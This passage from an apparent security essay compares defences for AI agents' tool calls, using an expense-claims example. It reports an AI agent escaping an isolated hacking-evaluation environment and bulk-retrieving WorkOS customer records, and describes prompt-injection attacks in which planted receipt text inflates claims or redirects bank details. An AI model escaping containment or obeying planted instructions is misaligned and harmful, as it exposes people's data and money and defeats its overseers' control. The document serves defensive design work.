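In the test, GPT-4.1 translated the refined tasks without mistakes, as did three other models on some of them. Each service would pay between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task for the translation. The researchers expect that occasional errors would mostly cause unnecessary questions, because a service asks about any call it has no rule for. That is reasonable for random errors, but the agent and the service may use similar models and misread a request in the same way. If both take "my balance" to mean the wrong account, the wrong payment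 will match the slice.

None of the 634 calls exactly repeated a correct one, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could make the same $300 payment twice. The test also didn't include attacks on the translation step. Sharma and colleagues argue that outsiders can't plant instructions for the translating model because it has no access to outside data, but the model reads the tool descriptions of every connected server, and a hostile server could hide instructions there.

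Services also receive more information about the user than they would with ordinary OAuth, because every connected service gets the full text of the task. A manager who wrote "file these receipts and draft my resignation letter" would reveal her resignation to the expenses service. A service may also receive values from other services that it needs for its check, as Chase receives the Citi balance. The researchers answer that a service can't check a call against a task it hasn't received.

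A simpler proposal doesn't show the service the user's task. SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, suggests that the program around the model sign a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the user's request together with the operation it declares. The tool then refuses any other operation. This keeps the request private, and if the declared operation is to submit a claim, the tool would refuse to change a bank account. But the tool can't tell from the hash whether an operation follows from the request, and it would accept an inflated claim because submitting a claim is the declared operation.

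### Rules on tools and their arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and restricts its arguments, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and updates them as the agent learns more.

For the receipts, the first rules might allow only a search of the manager's mailbox. Once the agent has found the receipts, the model would propose a rule that lets the agent submit claims in her name. Progent compares the new rules with the old ones using a solver, a program that checks logical conditions. It applies the new rules immediately if they only restrict the agent further, but someone has to approve them if they allow any additional call. A rule that let the agent follow a planted instruction to change the manager's bank account would therefore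 need approval.

The solver compares how much the rules allow but can't determine whether a restriction is right. Suppose the rules already allow claims of any amount, and text in the twelfth receipt leads the model to restrict the next claim to exactly $900. The new rule is narrower, so Progent applies it without asking for approval, and the agent submits the false claim.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents. Shi and colleagues assumed in both tests that the user approved every expansion of the rules, so the results don't depend on a careful user. With a security-conscious reviewer, the share on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6 per cent of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

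These tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8 per cent of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it. Progent prevents fewer attacks when the model already resists most of them, but it is still worth having for a service that handles money.

The current version of Progent derives rules from the user's request, so it no longer fits where Sharma and colleagues put it, among systems whose rules are independent of the task. PAuth still has an advantage over Progent when one value depends on another, because a service can verify the original value and repeat the calculation.

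### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, control how outside text can influence an agent's actions. In CaMeL, one model plans the work from the user's request alone, and a second model handles untrusted text. For the receipts, the first model would plan to extract an amount from each one and submit a claim. Because the first model never reads the receipts, their text couldn't add a step that changes the bank account, but it could still make the second model extract the wrong amount.

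Like SOPGuard, the same-origin system for agents, FIDES labels the data an agent handles, but its labels record how confidential and trustworthy the data is. A rule can then keep untrusted data from reaching a sensitive operation. In the running example, only the twelfth receipt came from an outsider, so the company could hold that claim for approval and let the other eleven through. But if nearly all the receipts came from outside vendors, the manager would face almost as many approval requests as with SOPGuard.

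Both systems have drawbacks. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and affects how well it completes tasks, while FIDES requires someone to label the data sources in advance. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, add that both systems build security policies into their architecture, so users can't easily adapt them. A later system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives users some influence.

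### A custodian that holds the credential

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a separate program, the custodian, holds the credential instead of the agent. The agent describes the operation it wants, and the user's device displays it. If the user approves, she signs it with a passkey, a login key that never leaves her device. The custodian then performs exactly that operation and returns only the result to the agent.

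Her signature covers this value:

β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*))

Here, *o* is the complete description of the operation and *r* is a random value that the custodian accepts only once. H is a hash function, the symbol ‖ joins pieces of data, and the label identifies the purpose of the signature. If someone changes the amount after the manager signs, H(*o*) changes and the custodian rejects the signature. Her approval also supplies a key that the custodian needs to unlock the credential.

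One signature can cover a list of operations, so the manager could approve twelve claims at once. For something less risky, such as reading her inbox, she could also issue a standing grant that the custodian would accept any number of times until it expired.

The protocol added 0.76 milliseconds to each call in a test that used software in place of a real passkey device. That excludes the time the user needs to read and approve the operation, which is likely to be most of the delay. Yu and colleagues leave measuring that time to future work. They also acknowledge that SUDP will carry out a dangerous operation if the device displays it correctly and the user approves it.

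The test results can't rank these designs, because they measure different things. It is more useful to compare what each one has to trust, and how the $900 claim could still get through:

| Design | What must be trustworthy | How the false claim could pass |
|---|---|---|
| PAuth | The user's review, and each service's model and data | She signs a task that contains the false amount |
| Progent | The program that checks calls, and whoever approves new rules | The rules allow $900 |
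| CaMeL and FIDES | The program that runs the agent, its labels and its policy | The policy lets amounts from outsiders' text into claims |
| SUDP | The custodian, the user's device and her review | She approves the operation without noticing the amount |

All of them can stop planted text from making the agent change the bank account without approval. The amount is harder to check because the agent has to take it from the receipt, and somebody has to decide whether the receipt is right.

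### What people approve

How much an approval protects the user depends partly on what it covers. With SUDP, the user approves one exact operation or a fixed list, while with PAuth she approves a task, including calls whose values she hasn't seen. An "always allow" button can cover every future use of a tool, which is how Muse could send a home address without asking again.

How well a confirmation prompt protects the user also depends on what it shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the underlying invoices into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user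 no reason to refuse.

The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
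| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information was clearly associated with fewer unsafe approvals. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After statistical adjustment, stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

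Real users probably do worse, because half of the requests in this study were unsafe and the participants had nothing to do except review them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary work. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

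Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage. But the decline over the session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

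Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust in the agent.

Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. They may reject many for reasons unrelated to security, such as poor design, but they evidently read plans more closely than individual commands. This somewhat supports showing the manager one list of twelve claims instead of twelve separate prompts.

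Asking users for approval less often doesn't guarantee better decisions, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting something. The third group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the first group.

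This happened mainly because participants put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group.

Many users switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

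Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended either to ask users for approval very often or to rely on automatic reviews that users couldn't inspect or control well. None of the 21 research proposals they surveyed combined little effort for the user with formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

Automatic review can still be better than review by a tired person. In the test with the swapped command, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 planted attacks succeeded against three Claude models that used the check. That result is weaker evidence that the check works, because only 0.09 per cent of the attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

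### Where to place the check

A company can check calls in the program that runs the agent, in a gateway, or in the service. Each place has access to different information:

| Information | Agent program | Gateway | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | Only if the agent program sends it | Only if the agent program sends it |
| Text the agent has read | Yes | Only text that passed through the gateway | Only the service's own replies |
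| Calls to other services | This agent's calls | Calls that pass through the gateway | No |
| Who submitted a claim | Only by asking the service | Only by asking the service | Yes |
| Calls from unknown agents | No | Only if they use the gateway | Yes, if they reach the service |

The agent program is the natural place to track data sources, because it handles everything the model reads. It can also check calls to tools built into the agent, which may never cross the network. But the owners of the expenses service can't make every agent include these checks, and malware that takes over the agent program could turn them off.

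Progent can run inside the agent program or as a proxy, which serves as a gateway. Shi and colleagues note that the proxy is easier to install but can't protect built-in tools that bypass it. Zhou and Zhang describe other systems that control browser requests or whole programs, and so catch actions that a check on tool calls may miss.

A gateway also has to know what each tool does. Yan built a proxy in which a model sorts tools into categories using their names, descriptions and expected inputs. On 100 deliberately difficult tools, the model agreed with human reviewers about the main type of action 90 per cent of the time. It doesn't examine the arguments of individual calls.

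The service has the most direct access to its own data and receives every call that could change it, including calls from agents that use a browser. Sharma and colleagues put PAuth at the service because they don't trust the agent. For services that can't adopt PAuth, they suggest a trusted proxy that checks each call and forwards it with an ordinary OAuth token, but security then depends on the proxy. SUDP's custodian also works with existing services, but the service receives only an ordinary credential and can't verify for itself that the user approved the call.

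The service has no information about what the agent has read, so it can't treat the twelfth receipt differently. If one company runs both the agent and the expenses service, the agent program could attach a signed label to each claim showing whether the amount came from an outsider's document. The service could then accept claims based on the manager's own records and hold the others. It would also have to hold any unlabeled claim from an agent, because an agent program that doesn't track its sources can't identify where the amount came from.

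## Which public-endpoint controls help, and what they leave open

Most systems that check calls against a user's task are still research prototypes, but a company can already give the expenses service the ordinary defences of a public endpoint. A data leak at the login software company WorkOS in October 2026 shows what can happen to an internal tool that lacks these defences.

### The WorkOS incident

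WorkOS's sales staff looked up customer accounts in an internal tool that combined customer relationship management (CRM) data with support and communication records. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), an AI agent retrieved records from the tool in bulk on 30 October. The agent had escaped from an isolated environment where a security researcher was running it to measure its hacking ability.

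The agent took contact details, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS's first bulletin, reported no evidence of access to the company's production services. The researcher later came forward and told WorkOS that they had deleted the data without sharing it.

WorkOS lists four gaps in the tool's protection:

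- Anyone on the internet could reach its API, though WorkOS had meant it to be private.
- The API accepted a predictable credential that was only for developers' own machines.
- It had no rate limits.
- Monitoring missed the agent, which first got in on 25 October. WorkOS noticed five days later, after the bulk retrieval had ended, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system.

This agent was an outsider with a weak credential, not acting for an authenticated user, and a human intruder could have done the same. The incident is good evidence that internal tools need ordinary defences, but it doesn't show whether those defences are enough when an employee's agent calls those tools with valid permissions.

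It also shows that a service can be secured as a public endpoint without being publicly accessible. WorkOS removed public access to the tool and strengthened its authentication. Removing public access alone would have kept this agent out, but any person or agent already on the network could still have used the predictable credential.

### Authenticating every request

If the expenses service rejects every request that lacks a valid token issued for that service, a stranger who gets onto the company's network can't read or change any claims. OWASP calls failing to do this "broken authentication" in its 2023 list of API risks.

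The main difficulty is finding the existing callers. A nightly payroll job may have read approved claims for years without a credential, and it will fail when the service's owners start requiring one. If they exempt the job, anyone who can imitate it can also get in without a credential.

Authentication doesn't stop the manager's agent from following planted text, because the agent's token is genuine. Agents that run on users' own devices are also easier to imitate than agents on a company server, because they often can't keep a secret that proves their identity. Curity suggests recording this difference in the token, so that the service can require the user's confirmation when the proof of the agent's identity is weak.

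### Checking rights per object and per function

OWASP distinguishes three authorization mistakes. With "broken object level authorization", the manager could approve claims from another team. With "broken function level authorization", an employee who isn't a manager could approve claims. With "broken object property level authorization", an employee could submit his own claim with an extra field that marks it as already approved.

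Twenty, an open-source CRM platform, had a flaw of the first kind in its tool for monitoring AI agents. Debian's *CVE-2026-55583* explains that the software checked that the caller had logged in to some workspace, but not that the requested record belonged to that workspace. The database stored each record's workspace, but the query didn't use it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52081 · Twentyhq · Twenty* (2026) rates the severity at 7.6 out of 10.

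One missing permission check is enough to let an attack through, even when the other checks are correct. In a demonstration by Bishop Fox, an ordinary user of a support system couldn't read or edit other people's tickets but could delete them. The testers called the tool server directly, without a language model, so the attack didn't depend on an agent.

The expenses service has four operations, and each can concern the caller, someone on the caller's team, or anyone else. That makes twelve cases to write rules for and test, and the service must look up which case applies to each request. These checks stop the shared assistant from exceeding an employee's rights and the manager's agent from approving her own claims, but they still allow the change to her bank account.

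### Input, request rates and error messages

Input validation is useful against agents because it can enforce business rules as well as format rules. If the service requires a separate review for claims above $500, the inflated $900 claim from the twelfth receipt doesn't go through automatically. However, an attacker who learns the limit can ask for $490, and a genuine $800 hotel bill has to wait for a person to review it.

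OWASP covers missing rate limits under "unrestricted resource consumption". A limit of twenty claims an hour lets the agent file twelve receipts but stops a faulty agent from submitting more than twenty in that hour. It doesn't stop a harmful call made within the limit. To prevent duplicates, the service can require a unique number with each claim and ignore any claim that repeats a number.

Rate limits also slow data theft but don't limit the total taken. An intruder limited to 100 records an hour could still have collected 12,000 from WorkOS between 25 and 30 October. The slower pace might even have helped the intruder, since unusually heavy use caught the employee's attention.

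Limiting what a service reveals in its replies makes it harder for an outsider to find targets. Bishop Fox's testers learned the range of valid ticket numbers from a status tool that returned more than its users needed. OWASP includes overly detailed error messages under "security misconfiguration". However, honest agents also get less information when a call fails, and an agent under an outsider's influence can still read any records its user is allowed to read.

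### Keeping an inventory and a log

OWASP's term for losing track of services is "improper inventory management". WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger controls, but the sales tool was still on the old one. An inventory of each tool's platform, owner and exposure would have made that easier to notice.

Companies can find some forgotten services by using the same methods as attackers. Bishop Fox's testers scanned a network for open ports, then checked two addresses that tool servers commonly use. A scan like this misses a tool server that runs on a developer's laptop and communicates only with programs on that laptop.

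The inventory should include the addresses a system trusts as well as the services it runs. Okta describes a flaw in Salesforce's agent product that let planted text send customer data to a domain on the product's list of trusted addresses. The domain's registration had expired, and it was available for $5.

Logging can shorten an incident and show afterwards what happened, but it doesn't block requests. It requires storage, protection for the personal data in the log, and someone to respond to alerts.

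### How much one task may gather

A public endpoint usually checks whether a caller may see each record, but doesn't limit how much the caller can learn by combining many records. Database designers have known for decades that individually harmless answers can be harmful together. Suppose a system reveals only average salaries. If ten people earn an average of $60,000 and nine of them average $58,000, the tenth earns 10 × 60,000 − 9 × 58,000 = $78,000.

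Surapani and colleagues argue that agents make this worse because companies build them to combine sources. An agent allowed to read a calendar, a mailbox and expense claims could infer from a taxi receipt and a blocked afternoon that an employee is having medical treatment, though no single record mentions it.

The expenses service can limit what an agent collects from it. Curity gives the example of a token that allows an agent to read transactions only after a certain date, below a certain amount, and outside sensitive categories such as health. The service could also set a budget, such as thirty claims per task, if requests carry a task number that the agent can't change. Without that number, it would have to count by user or by hour, and two legitimate tasks could use up each other's allowance. A budget at one service also doesn't limit what the agent collects from others.

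### Who sees the answer

When the manager uses the web application, the service's reply appears on her screen, but an agent may post it in a shared channel. In Okta's example, a junior analyst asks about the compensation budget in Slack. A CFO's agent retrieves salary files and posts an answer that includes the CEO's pay. The access checks cover only the CFO, not the other people in the channel.

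When an agent answers in a shared chat channel, Okta recommends finding out who will see the answer before the agent retrieves anything, then fetching only what all of them may read. This is safer than filtering the finished answer because the agent never holds files that some of them may not read, such as salary files. But the service needs the channel's member list, which only the agent program or the chat system can provide. Someone who joins the channel later may also be able to read the old messages.

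EchoLeak and the ServiceNow flaw fit this problem poorly, although Okta, which sells software for this calculation, presents them as cases of it. In EchoLeak, the employee was the only intended reader, and the data left through an image address. At ServiceNow, the attacker posed as someone else, so a check on that person's rights would have passed. Checking the audience helps with shared channels, but it can't replace controls on where an agent sends data or on who is calling.

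### Stopping a task halfway

Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user gives an agent permission to query a database for an hour, then cancels that permission after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 should fail, but an ordinary one-hour token would normally let it through.

A live check with the authorization server makes a cancellation effective immediately, but it adds a network request to each call, and the service stops working if that server is down. The alternative is tokens that last only a few minutes. Curity advises against giving agents refresh tokens, which let a program renew its access by itself. Without them, the agent has to return to the authorization server whenever its token expires, and the server can refuse to issue a new one. The expenses service could combine the two, using short-lived tokens for reading claims and a live check for changes to bank accounts.

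Surapani and colleagues list several reasons to withdraw an agent's access besides cancellation by the user: a finished task, a changed model or prompt, abnormal calls and a detected injection. They recommend that companies be able to suspend an agent without deleting its identity, so that investigators keep its records.

### Undoing an action

The service has to handle the case where the manager cancels after the agent has filed seven of the twelve claims. It could keep claims as drafts until the task ends, or let her withdraw them at any time before payment. Neither option requires the service to work out whether an instruction came from a receipt.

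If the bank account details change, the service could wait a day before using the new ones and notify the manager in the meantime. The notice should go somewhere the agent can't reach, because planted text could lead the agent to delete a notice in the mailbox it manages or mark it as read.

Some public services, such as banks, already delay risky changes. Delays are more widely useful with agents because they also help when an agent misreads a legitimate document. They can't help with leaks, because once people in a channel have read someone's salary, nobody can undo the disclosure.

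### Logs that name the user and the agent

Surapani and colleagues consider a call that carries a valid credential but can't be traced to a person's task more dangerous than an unauthenticated call, because the credential makes it look legitimate. That is debatable while a service still accepts unauthenticated calls, since anyone can use it. Untraceable calls are the harder problem once the service stops accepting unauthenticated ones.

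A log should therefore contain both identities, the rule that allowed the call and, where possible, the documents that influenced it. It should also be hard to alter. In a hash chain, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before:

*h*ₙ = H(*entry*ₙ ‖ *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company needs to keep a recent one in a separate system.

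Even a perfect log can't prove that the manager intended the $900 claim, and Surapani and colleagues don't think more cryptography can change that.

### Seven requirements for agent authorization

From a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements for authorizing agents. They rate existing arrangements against them, including an MCP tool server that uses OAuth and Bedrock Agents, Amazon's platform for running agents:

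| Requirement | In the expenses example | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Every call leads back to the manager | Partial | Substantial |
| Explicit delegation | The agent's task and limits are in a form the service can check | Substantial | Partial |
| Rights that only narrow | A helper agent never gets more than the receipt agent has | None | None |
| Limits on aggregation | The agent can't piece together more than the task needs | None | None |
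| Validity over time | Rights end when the task does | Substantial | Substantial |
| Enforcement on each call | A check outside the model can refuse | Substantial | Substantial |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Nobody can quietly change the record | Partial | Substantial |

They find that limiting aggregation is the least satisfied requirement. None of the ten families of mechanisms they reviewed, from access tokens to sandboxes, gets more than a partial rating for it. Capability systems guarantee that rights are narrowed within their own boundaries, but agents from different developers lack a shared way to prove this narrowing. Several research systems can check each call, but no standard requires every agent's calls to pass through such a check.

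These ratings are judgements by two of the researchers, and "none" means only that they found nothing in the sources they reviewed. Some ratings are also generous. For example, Bedrock gets "substantial" for attribution because each call can be traced to the agent's account, even though it can't be traced to the user. The expenses service would also need to know which user the agent was acting for.

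Surapani and colleagues consider attribution and enforcement essential even in the simplest deployment, with one agent in one company, and audit important for compliance. They consider the other four less urgent there because the chain of delegation is short. Those four seem more urgent than that when the agent reads text from outsiders. The manager's receipt agent fits their description, and explicit delegation with narrow rights keeps it away from her bank account.

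### What national agencies have said

Official advice on ordinary API security is detailed, and NIST's 2025 guidelines already recommend most of the controls above for internal services. Advice specific to agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues outlined a possible NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for comments. The project would apply existing standards, including OAuth and zero trust, to identify agents separately from people, link them to users, log their actions and track where their data came from.

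In that paper, Booth and colleagues pose many of the hardest points as open questions, including how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, how to tell whether a user may see what an agent has aggregated, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. They restrict the initial project to agents inside enterprises, where a company has more control and visibility, and leave agents from untrusted sources for later. This supports the view that a company's own agents are a different case from unknown callers on the internet.

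*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, summarizes them on its project web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"), and still invites feedback. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) then argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. NIST says many of the difficulties are the same ones that have troubled identity systems for decades, and advises companies to build on existing standards. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

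In September 2026, NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, finalised guidelines for federal cloud systems to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers (NIST, 2026; Jadhav, 2026). The guidelines cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, including those for APIs (Jadhav, 2026). They are relevant to stolen tokens and slow revocation, but protecting a token doesn't help when its rightful holder makes the harmful call.

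*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which is advice to Australia's industry department and not government policy, divides deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may govern them all, several may share rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The company has the most control in the first case, where its own agents call its own expenses service and it can change or shut down any agent. It loses some of that control in the second case and more in the third.

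Singapore's framework for agentic AI includes traceability and auditability, according to Surapani and colleagues. India's government cybersecurity team, CERT-In, has warned that agents reached confidential corporate data, as reported in *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns* (Abdullahi, 2026).

### What surveys show about current practice

In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 70 per cent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Eighty-four per cent said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

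Only about a quarter of respondents chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI. It was the least popular choice, although most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says this is because companies don't want to interrupt a useful agent, so they put off restricting it until they understand it better. His explanation is plausible, though Illumio has an interest in it because it sells products that restrict connections between systems.

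In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, an identity company, 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a person across all their environments. Surapani and colleagues cite the survey but caution that such figures may reflect selection bias or commercial interest. Okta cites McKinsey's figure that 80 per cent of organisations have encountered risky behaviour from agents. McKinsey advises companies on AI, and "risky behaviour" can cover anything from a harmless attempt to a serious leak.

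These surveys suggest that many companies lack complete records of what their agents do, but the surveys can't show how many internal services accept calls without proper checks.

### Grading services by the harm a call can do

The table compares the main failures with the ordinary controls, with proper delegation, and with additional checks for agents:

| Failure | Public-endpoint controls | Delegation with narrow rights | Additional check |
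|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider calls the service directly | Authentication stops it | Not needed | Not needed |
| A shared assistant exceeds an employee's rights | Per-object checks stop it if the employee's identity is reliable | Supplies that identity | Not needed |
| Planted text changes the manager's bank account | Don't stop it | Stops it if the agent lacks that right | Her confirmation outside the agent, or a delay |
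| Planted text inflates a claim | Stop amounts above a ceiling | Doesn't stop it | Review of amounts from outsiders' documents |
| The agent misreads an honest receipt | Stop amounts above a ceiling | Doesn't stop it | Review, or time to withdraw the claim |
| A thief uses a stolen token | Expiry and audience checks limit it | Narrow rights limit it | Live check before risky calls |
| The agent gathers too much | Rate limits slow it | Narrow rights reduce it | Budget for each task |
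| The wrong people see the answer | Don't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Check on the audience before retrieval |
| The agent continues after cancellation | Stop it when the token expires | Doesn't stop it | Live check, or very short tokens |

Few companies could add every check to every service, and many would gain little from doing so. Surapani and colleagues suggest dividing calls by risk. Under their scheme, a narrow token and a log are enough for low-risk reads. Medium-risk operations need a check by the service or a gateway. Payments, deletions, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders need fresh approval from the user.

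In the expenses example, reading the manager's earlier claims would be low risk, submitting a claim medium, and approving a claim or changing a bank account high. A single risk grade for the whole service would be either too strict for reading claims or too lax for changing a bank account, so grading each operation makes more sense. A service with no high-risk operations could keep fairly simple checks.

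Grading also reduces delays. Surapani and colleagues estimate that fully checking a call's task, delegation and sources may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per call, full checks would add 1.4 seconds to the fourteen calls for the receipts, but 30 seconds to a task with 300 calls. They warn that attackers could exploit grading by sending many borderline calls to overload the slower check.

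The greater danger is grading a service wrongly. A company that thought only about payments and deletions would probably have put WorkOS's sales tool near the bottom, even though the tool collected customer data from several systems in one place. The grade should therefore reflect the worst single change a caller could make, how much data a caller could read in total, and how many people that data concerns. Authentication and per-object checks should apply at every grade, because they are most likely to be missing from services that nobody considers important.

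Some rules should also be absolute. If managers may never approve their own claims, a request's low risk score shouldn't allow an exception. The company also has to repeat the grading when an agent gains a tool, even if the service hasn't changed. Reading claims is low risk for an agent that can only file receipts, but no longer is once that agent can also email strangers.
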